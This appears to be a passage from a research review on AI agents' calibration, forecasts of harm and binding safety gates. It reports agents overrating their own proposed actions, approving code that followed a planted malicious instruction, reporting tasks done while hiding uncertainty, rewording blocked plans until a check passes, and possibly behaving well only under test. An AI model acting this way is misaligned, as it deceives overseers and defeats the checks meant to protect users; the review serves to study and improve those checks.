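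In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine contracts, one at a time, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each task. All the models remained overconfident, even after seeing their earlier failures. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, so the bad decisions came mainly from those estimates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. The researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning for these two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

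In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models were no better at predicting their success than non-reasoning models.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after 100 difficult software tasks. Each estimate came from a separate agent that used the same model as the one doing the task and could read the code but not run it. In the table, the estimates from before the task and from the bug-finding review were calculated by adding the published overconfidence to the actual success rate.

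| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's estimates fell on nearly every task, and slightly more on those it went on to solve, so its 17% does not show useful caution. Estimates were no more accurate after the models saw the finished work. The AUROC was 0.51–0.58 for the ordinary review and 0.53–0.64 for the estimates made beforehand, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the task, all three predicted the same result in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those.

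Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic. In one case, a small fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25%, having noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so they distinguished the two no better than before.

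Lin and colleagues found that the confidence agents stated during tasks of up to 50 steps didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining estimates from different stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

They also show that multiplying well-calibrated estimates for single steps can give the wrong chance of success for the whole task. As with long forecasts, the true chance depends on whether errors at different steps tend to occur together.

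Training and better estimation methods can reduce overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent at each step according to how well its confidence matches the final result, and reports that this can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of that result. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) breaks the claim that a task is complete into smaller claims and uses the agent's record to estimate how likely each is to be true. On three benchmarks, this gave better-calibrated estimates than asking for a number or sampling repeatedly. Both methods still estimate the chance that a task succeeds rather than the chance that an action causes harm.

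### The thin evidence on estimates of harm

An agent can complete its task and still cause harm, so an accurate estimate of success can be a poor guide to the risk of harm. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed 95.1% of tasks but only 37.0% without causing harm. An agent that accurately estimated its chance of success would have been about 95% confident, even though 58% of its runs would have completed the task and caused harm. The benchmark targets this kind of failure, so the gap doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

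Agents may also be unaware of harm they have just caused. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on faults that leave it unclear whether an action, such as sending an email, has gone through. In 1,279 sessions, an agent repeated an action that had already worked. It reported the task as completed in 90% of these sessions, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

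Few studies seem to test directly whether agents' stated probabilities of harm match how often harm occurs. Some safety scores can't be tested this way. For example, the scale in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives the same score to a likely mild harm and a possible severe one, so nobody can work out a probability from the score.

The closest evidence comes from guard models and from predictors trained on labelled plans. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that even the best guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4 points for users' requests and 11.4 for models' replies. These guards judge whether text belongs to an unsafe category rather than predict what an action will do. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to estimate whether an agent's plan is unsafe,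 using nine features such as the number of steps and whether any is irreversible. After recalibration, its ECE was 1.3 points, which is excellent by the field's standards but still larger than the 0.9-point error that reversed the $200 decision. The plans came from nine templates, and their labels recorded what the designers considered unsafe, not the results of carrying out the plans.

Risk estimates can be tested more directly in robotics because a robot's safety is easier to observe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts the chance that a system steered by camera images, such as a racing car, will stay safe. Recalibration consistently reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), even for forecasts many steps ahead. Office agents don't have a comparable number of repeated trials with known outcomes.

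### Recalibration on past cases

A developer who has records of past actions and their outcomes can use them to correct the agent's risk estimates. Suppose the agent estimated a 0.1% risk of serious loss for each of 5,000 past deletions, and 50 of them caused one. The developer can replace future estimates of 0.1% with 1%. Platt scaling corrects the whole range of estimates by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to past cases. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, and temperature scaling adjusts every estimate with a single number.

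None of these methods can separate actions that received the same original estimate. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 42 points to 1. But the original estimates had barely distinguished successes from failures, so most corrected estimates were presumably close to the 35% average. The same limit appears in a simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), where isotonic regression cut the ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%.

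In that simulation, each action had a chance of failing and a level of severity if it failed. When the check gave the most scrutiny to the actions most likely to fail, 14.8% of sessions contained a serious failure. When it also considered severity and whether the action was reversible, the figure fell to 7.0%. Using uncalibrated estimates in this broader check raised the figure by only 1.2 percentage points. Calibration therefore mattered less than knowing which failures would be severe, although Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each safeguard works instead of measuring it.

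Recalibration also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If the company installs a deletion tool that also erases backups, the agent may keep estimating 0.1%, and the correction will still raise this to 1%, although the risk of a serious loss is now higher. Replacing the agent can also make the correction wrong, because the new one may give 0.1% to quite different accounts. And once the check starts blocking the actions that look riskiest, nobody finds out whether they would have caused harm, so the developer has fewer cases for correcting the highest estimates.

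Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested whether a predictor of agents' success stays reliable when the agent changes. The study used 4,989 records of ten models attempting 500 software tasks. Cao trained the predictor on some of the models to forecast success or failure partway through a task, then applied it to a model it had never seen. The predictor showed no general breakdown, but two errors persisted through every check on the first benchmark. It was overconfident by about 14 points when it forecast success for GPT-5-mini, and by about 11 points when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. A second benchmark didn't confirm either error, partly because the predictor's confidence there never got high enough to forecast success. A corrected estimate may therefore still be accurate for a new agent, but a developer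 can't know without testing it on that agent.

Past cases can be very informative when the new case falls within their range. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models saw other agents' results on cybersecurity tasks, then estimated how often a new agent would succeed. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between estimated and actual success rates, was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the new agent did better than every agent the panel had seen.

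### Whether an agent can fairly rate its own proposal

An agent may underestimate the risk of an action it has just proposed, such as deleting forty accounts. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code and computer actions. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had submitted, or earlier in the same conversation, as the model's own work. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code that had followed a planted malicious instruction. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

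The bias came mainly from seeing the action as part of the model's own side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. The bias was also much weaker for code that another model had written, so a developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of examples may miss it. Claude Sonnet 4 separated correct from incorrect code written by GPT-5 with an AUROC of 0.99, even when the code was presented as its own. When models rated code they had written themselves, AUROC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 in the same reply as the code.

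A developer can avoid much of this bias by sending the proposed action to a new conversation, even with the same model, but that doesn't make the estimate calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were separate agents and still greatly overestimated the chance of success. When the researchers swapped reviewers on 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's work higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Both were overconfident whichever model had done the work. A reviewer built on the same model may also share the agent's blind spots, as the two shop agents did in Project Vend. If neither knows that the payment run uses finance-02, both may put the risk at 0.1%, and their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

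## Whether a forecast changes what the agent does

An accurate forecast prevents harm only if the agent asks for it, understands it and acts on it. Suppose the office agent has a tool that would correctly predict that deleting finance-02 will stop the payment run. The agent may never use the tool, or it may run the tool but mistake the predicted stoppage for an unrelated fault. It may also understand the forecast and delete the account anyway. The payment run fails in all three cases, and a better world model would not prevent the failure.

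A developer can make forecasts optional, letting the agent decide when to consult one and how to respond. The alternative is a binding gate, which checks each action and blocks any that is forecast to cause harm, even if the agent disagrees with the forecast.

### A simulator that is always right

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator that could not be wrong, because it was an exact copy of the environment. Before acting, an agent could try its moves there and see the results. The study tested nine models that accept images on four kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice, and one wrong move can drop it into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and a box against a wall may be stuck for good. The other two tasks were finding a place in a simulated building and moving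 objects with a robot arm.

The researchers compared agents with no simulator, agents that could choose to use one, and agents instructed to use one before every real move.

| Model | Episodes in which it used the optional simulator | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
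| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

Most models skipped the optional simulator in a large share of episodes, and six of the nine did worse when they had access to it. A prompt that favoured the simulator barely changed how often they used it. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-4o's usage rate went from 12.9% to 13.7% and GPT-5's from 7.4% to 7.2%. On a separate set of questions about pictures, GPT-5 never used the simulator, which was a video generator.

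When the simulator is optional, a drop of a few points in the table reveals little about the value of the forecasts. In Qian and colleagues' results for each task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 navigation episodes, but 31% of the episodes ended differently from the run without it, about half of them better and half worse. The simulator can't have caused those changes. The longer instructions, which described the tool, may have, or the results may simply vary from run to run.

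The drops with compulsory simulation are larger, but they come partly from a limit on turns. An episode lasted at most 15 turns, and each simulation used one. GPT-4o-mini used an average of 12.3 of its 14.4 turns on simulations, leaving about two for acting. It could have kept half its turns for acting by simulating once before each move, so repeated simulation was part of the problem. On FrozenLake, where one mistake can end the task, GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 91% when simulation was compulsory. The gain is only nine episodes out of 64, but it suggests that a capable model can use foresight when the danger is simple and visible.

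To find out what went wrong, Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand and then had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched theirs in 82% of the 60. Many agents kept replanning without making progress. Others asked for a vague simulation and misread the result, or discounted a result that contradicted their first idea and became more confident in that idea. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm one plan rather than to compare several. An office agent that asked only whether deleting finance-02 would succeed would get a correct "yes" but learn nothing about the payment run.

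Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate and compare several options, and that they will need training to do this. In a small trial, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 successful sessions. Its use of the simulator rose by about 13%, but its success on FrozenLake rose only from 45% to 48%. All of these scores measure whether agents complete tasks, not whether they avoid harm.

### Optional forecasts and binding gates

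Zhao and colleagues tested newer models and measured safety directly. In their abstract, they mention seven "policy models" (models that choose actions), but the experiments they describe used four policy models and seven predictors. In the main comparison, each policy model also made its own forecasts, as in SafePred.

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*). The requests are harmless, but an agent can break a rule while carrying them out, for example by opening a record it doesn't need or sending private information to the wrong recipient. The safety score falls from 100 as violations build up, and severe ones count for more. A separate completion score gives credit for partly finished work.

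| Acting model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, binding gate | Completion, no forecast | Completion, optional forecast | Completion, binding gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

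The binding gate raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion hardly changed for Qwen and Gemini but fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Optional forecasts lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

Zhao and colleagues also kept Qwen as the acting model and used other models as predictors. The gate then raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini's forecasts and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, while optional forecasts lowered it by 5.9 and 4.8. Each comparison had its own baseline without forecasts, and the three baselines were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Scores can therefore differ by two points without any change to the agent, which makes the 2.7-point gain with Gemini's forecasts doubtful. The gains of 8.3 for Qwen and 10.1 for GLM are less doubtful, and so is the harm from optional forecasts, since Qwen's score fell with all three predictors.

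How agents used optional forecasts helps explain why the forecasts were of so little use. On the digital tasks, the four models consulted a forecast at least once in 25–47% of sessions. They changed their next action afterward 88–95% of the time, but corrected unsafe actions at a rate of only 0–20%. GPT-5.6 Terra's correction rate was zero, so the forecasts probably don't explain why its safety score was 2.6 points higher when they were available.

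The results were less favourable on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The measure is the share of sessions in which the agent both finished the task and passed every safety check. The gate raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM, from 27.5% to 26.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 23.0% to 22.4% for Qwen. When forecasts were optional, GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted one, yet its share still fell to 22.0%. Since a 5.5-point drop can occur without forecasts, only Gemini's gain stands out clearly as an effect of the gate.

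The gate also greatly increased token use. On the digital tasks, agents used about 135,000 tokens per task without forecasts, 288,000 with optional forecasts and 850,000 with the gate, which is 6.3 times the baseline. On the household tasks, the gate multiplied token use by about 3.2. Much of the increase comes from resending the history and the rules to the predictor for each check, and from making new proposals after a block.

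### Risk recall at longer horizons

In a separate test on recorded sessions, Zhao and colleagues measured how well the seven predictors predicted violations. Each predictor received the session up to some point, along with the next proposed action, and predicted whether a particular action would break a rule. That action was the proposed one at a horizon of one and a later one at longer horizons, up to the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

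Several models' risk recall fell sharply beyond the first action, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can stay high because most actions are harmless, as with the emulators that missed rare failures. The models also got worse at naming the rule an action would break. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well when it judged a later action directly, without first predicting the steps in between, and some models' recall recovered at longer horizons in the household tasks.

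Beyond the first action, a predictor must predict both the agent's choices and the environment's responses, so some of the drop probably comes from not knowing the agent's plans. A gate that makes a new forecast before every action avoids part of this difficulty, but the warning may come too late, as with any short forecast.

### Inverted and damaged forecasts

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the forecasts to see whether their content mattered, using the same binding gate and digital tasks. In four versions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of similar length, or garbled its key words. All four kept the verdict on whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block risky actions. In a fifth version, they inverted both the explanation and the verdict, so the gate allowed actions it would normally have blocked, and vice versa.

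The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B. The last column is safety times completion divided by 100, a rough measure of work done safely.

| Forecast | Safety | Completion | Safety × completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| Original verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Replaced by the result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66.3 |

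The inverted forecasts produced the highest safety score because the agent got almost nothing done. An inverted gate would let the office agent delete finance-02, but it would also block the harmless request for a list of accounts, so the agent would never get as far as proposing the deletion. Liu and colleagues found that violations in HarnessAudit accumulate as sessions get longer, so an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to commit one. GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, while Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

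A higher safety score alone is therefore not evidence of foresight. HarnessAudit's overall score accounts for this by multiplying safety by a weighted average in which completion counts for 70%. On the simpler product in the table, the normal gate still scored higher than no forecast for all four acting models, but only by 1.5 to 5.9 points.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from these tests that agents don't faithfully use what the forecasts contain. The result with unrelated explanations supports this only in part. Safety held up, as expected, since the gate still had the original verdicts. But completion fell by 10.5 points, which suggests that Qwen had been using the real explanations to find an acceptable way to continue after a block. Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both of Gemini's scores, so the content seems to have mattered there too.

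### Trial runs in a sandbox

In the trial-run version, the gate judged each proposed action by what it did in a copy of the current state and whether that broke the safety rules. Safety scores were nearly the same as with ordinary forecasts for Qwen (84.7 compared with 85.1) and GLM (73.8 compared with 74.5). Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion score rose from 88.2 to 89.7. Inaccurate forecasts therefore seem to have limited Gemini but not the other two.

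None of the three reached a perfect score, partly because a trial run covers one action at a time. Opening a customer's record may be harmless in the copy, but harm can follow three steps later when the agent puts the customer's address in an email. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the agent ignoring the trial's results in later decisions. The available safety checks may also have missed some violations in the copy, in which case the test wrongly reported an action as safe even though it had predicted the resulting state perfectly.

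### Zero-risk forecasts as reassurance

Zhao and colleagues also read individual sessions in which forecasts were optional. In three of the cases they describe, the agent had prepared an action before it received a forecast of zero risk, and it then carried out the action as planned.

In one of these, the agent had checked the claims in something it was about to publish, and the benchmark recorded no violation. In another, it was about to file a compliance report. The predictor looked for private data in the report, found none and gave a risk of zero. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a rule about access to a neighbouring case. In the third, the agent was handling an appeal to restore a deleted video. It took the predicted risk of zero as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for a formal dispute, and the benchmark again recorded a violation.

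The forecasts may not have caused these violations, since the agents had already planned the same actions. But a zero can discourage an agent from looking further. The predictor may have checked for one kind of harm and given a zero when it found none, while the agent took the zero to cover every kind. This could be why optional forecasts lowered Qwen's safety score, although three chosen cases can't show how often it happens.

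A binding gate has a related weakness, since it can allow an action it blocked earlier even when the danger has not changed. In one household task, the agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the forecast recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch that strip off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed it. The predictor's output mentioned that the strip was still live but rated the danger as manageable with careful pouring. The session failed its safety check.

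### What a fair test would need

The best argument for binding gates is that they apply whether or not the agent chooses to consult a forecast. When forecasts were optional, agents consulted none in more than half of the digital sessions, and they often made poor use of the ones they did consult. Gates raised the digital safety score for all four models and with all three predictors tested on Qwen. For an action such as deleting a live database, a developer might reasonably accept six times the cost and some unfinished tasks.

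But these results don't establish how much of the gain came from foresight. An agent behind a gate also has some of its actions blocked, has to think again, and uses several times as many tokens as an agent without forecasts. Each of these differences could reduce violations even if the forecasts were worthless. Inverting the forecasts didn't isolate the effect of foresight, because it changed how many actions the gate blocked as well as which ones.

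A better control would shuffle the forecasts among similar actions, so that the forecast for deleting finance-02 might describe the deletion of some other account. The gate would block about the same share of deletions, with equally detailed reasons, but the reasons would no longer fit the action. If the real forecasts prevented no more violations than the shuffled ones at the same level of completion, the gain would have to come from something other than foresight. Researchers should also compare the gate with an agent that reconsiders each action without a forecast and uses as many tokens, and repeat every condition often enough to measure how much scores vary by chance.

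None of this would show whether the agent understands a forecast. To test that, researchers need tasks in which the forecast contains a fact the agent could not otherwise know. They could mention the payment run in the office agent's forecast in half of the sessions and omit it in the other half, with no gate in either. An agent that deletes finance-02 equally often in both halves is not using the forecast.

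## Why passing the check does not show that an action is safe

A binding gate lets an action run only if it passes the check, so the important measure is how often passed actions are harmful. That depends on the check's risk recall, its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks) and the base rate (the share of proposed actions that are harmful).

### The probability of harm after a pass

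Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are harmful. The check flags 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Proposed | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

Of the 9,425 actions that pass, 20 are harmful, or 0.21%. With *h* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

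*P*(harm | pass) = *h*(1 − *r*) / [*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

The check cuts the risk per action almost fivefold, from 1% to 0.21%, but an agent may take many actions. Among 1,000 actions that pass, about two will be harmful on average, and if the harms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 88%. To bring that chance below 5%, the check would need a recall of about 99.5%.

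Harms may also come in batches, for example when one false belief about a server makes ten deletions harmful. If harms always came in tens, the chance of any harm in 1,000 actions that passed the check would fall to about 19%, but the company would suffer ten losses at once whenever harm occurred.

The same check gives very different results at other base rates.

| Harmful share of proposals | Risk after a pass | Chance of harm in 40 passed actions | Chance of harm in 1,000 passed actions |
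|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.8% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.21% | 8% | 88% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 60% | nearly 100% |

A developer who knows only a check's recall and false-alarm rate therefore can't say how risky a passed action is. The false-alarm rate affects this risk much less. With GPT-5.4's rates on ATBench (87.1% recall and 40% false alarms) and a base rate of 1%, the risk after a pass would be 0.22%, almost the same as in the example. The check would, however, block eight times as many harmless actions.

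### Choosing the best-looking forecast

The 0.21% figure applies to an agent that proposes each action once, without regard to the forecast. An agent that plans with forecasts compares several options and picks the one that looks best. An option may look best because it is good or because the model has overestimated it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even if none of the estimates is biased. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. With ten such options, the expected shortfall is 1.54. If the office agent's estimates were typically off by $1,000, the highest-rated of ten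 worthless plans would appear to be worth about $1,540 on average. The effect is smaller when the options really differ in value, which remained true after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar options. Suppose the true values of past plans averaged zero with a standard deviation of $500, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of $1,000. The agent should then multiply each estimate by 500² / (500² + 1,000²), or one-fifth, so $1,540 becomes $308. The adjustment works only if the developer knows roughly how large the errors are. It would not help much with a plan that looks good because the model leaves out the payment run.

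In reinforcement learning, researchers call the same problem model exploitation. An agent trained inside a learned model can try thousands of strategies, and Wang and colleagues note that this search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game by practising only inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing. When the imitation was at its most predictable, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the imitation's predictions more random, the trick worked less well, and the best version of the agent survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092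 in the real game.

An agent can get a similar result without training, by revising a blocked plan until it passes. Suppose it rewords a harmful plan without removing the harm, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the agent in the earlier example tried every action up to five times, about 67 of the 100 harmful actions would pass, along with nearly all the harmless ones. An action that passed would then have a 0.67% chance of being harmful, only a third lower than without the check.

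That example assumes that revision never helps. A good explanation of why a plan was blocked can lead the agent to remove the danger, which is the purpose of SafePred's guidance. But a check that covers only the latest version can't distinguish a plan that was made safer from one that was only reworded, so it would work better if it also used the earlier versions and the reasons they were blocked.

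### Checks that miss the same actions

A second check helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 20% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss the same actions, 20% still get past both. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that using several different models to detect malicious inputs could give a low combined failure rate, but their calculation depends on the models' errors being independent.

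Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why independent failures are unlikely. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version could work where another failed. Experiments in the 1980s found that this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason was that different teams made similar mistakes. The other is that some inputs are harder than others. Even if the teams have nothing in common, one version's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes the other versions more likely to fail on it too.

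Two checks together can miss far more harmful actions than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose half of all harmful deletions are obvious and both checks always catch them. The other half involve a hidden dependency, and each check misses 40% of those. Each check then misses 20% of harmful deletions overall, and multiplying those rates suggests that both miss 4%. But even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%.

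Two language models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes as well as hard cases. For example, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues compared usually agreed in advance on whether a task would succeed, and when they agreed, they were usually wrong. A second check helps more if it uses evidence the first didn't have, such as a search of the scheduled jobs for finance-02. A developer can estimate the benefit of a second check by running both on actions known to be harmful and counting how many the second catches that the first missed.

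### Use outside the tested conditions

The false-alarm rate, recall and the base rate all come from some set of tests, and any of them can change when people start to use the agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, so the same operating system may fail often at one site and rarely at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

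The check itself may change the base rate of harmful proposals. Suppose the office agent does well on routine clean-ups, where 1% of its proposals are harmful. Its managers then give it more delicate work, where 10% are harmful. Even if the check catches harm as well as before, the chance that a proposal that passes is harmful rises from 0.21% to 2.3%.

People can change the conditions under which a system was tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose safety record may no longer predict how safe it will be if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Hostile users are a bigger problem because they look for whatever the tests missed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry that an advanced system might recognize when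 it is being tested and behave well only then.

A developer can watch for some of these changes. The University of York gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain visibility and sensing conditions, which must keep checking on the road that those conditions still hold. An office agent could similarly notice that it is deleting a kind of account that was not in any of the tests, but it could hardly notice a change in something it never observes.

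### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials of actions that passed the check and finds no harm. The true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). If the rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harm in all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

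After 1,000 harmless trials, the upper bound is therefore 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.21% in the first example. An agent with a 0.21% risk would have a 12% chance of completing 1,000 trials without harm. The developer would need about three million harmless trials to show that the rate is below one in a million. If one of the *n* trials causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of such a record. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

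Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion about software. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This sounds extreme, but it allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

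*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without failure. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and each later repair improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing had to run almost 12 times as long to increase the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

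Track records and tests also give only limited assurance. If a company's last ten products all met the requirement, an observer with no other information should still give the next one an 8% chance of missing it. Someone with good reason to believe a program is extremely reliable before testing it may reasonably still believe so afterward, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief.

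Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast computers can run far more tests than in 1993, but reply that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judge of the results can be trusted. Both doubts apply to AI agents. An emulator biased toward success can produce a million trials without harm that are weak evidence about the real system. If the judge notices only half of all harms, *n* trials with no reported harm give an upper bound on the harm rate of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. More trials also won't reveal a kind of harm that the judge never recognizes.

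Testing can still be useful for ordinary office work, where a company may accept a failure rate of one in 1,000. About 3,000 representative trials without harm would support that rate. Littlewood and Strigini say they did not set a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

### What a pass can support

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state which respects and conditions it covers. "Deleting finance-02 is safe" does not do this. A pass could support the narrower claim that, according to the list of scheduled jobs at eleven o'clock, no job signs in with finance-02, and that its files are not on the legal department's list. Readers can see that this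 claim depends on the two lists, covers two kinds of harm, and may be out of date by noon.

The claim should also include the probability that its assumptions are true. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious method that counts every case where an assumption is false as a system failure. Suppose the check estimates a risk of 0.1% if the list of jobs is complete, and there is a 95% chance that it is. The overall risk is then at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the list is incomplete, so a more precise forecast would hardly lower it.

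### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary pass with a proof. In their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, a mathematical world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which other people can audit, showing that the system meets the specification or putting an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

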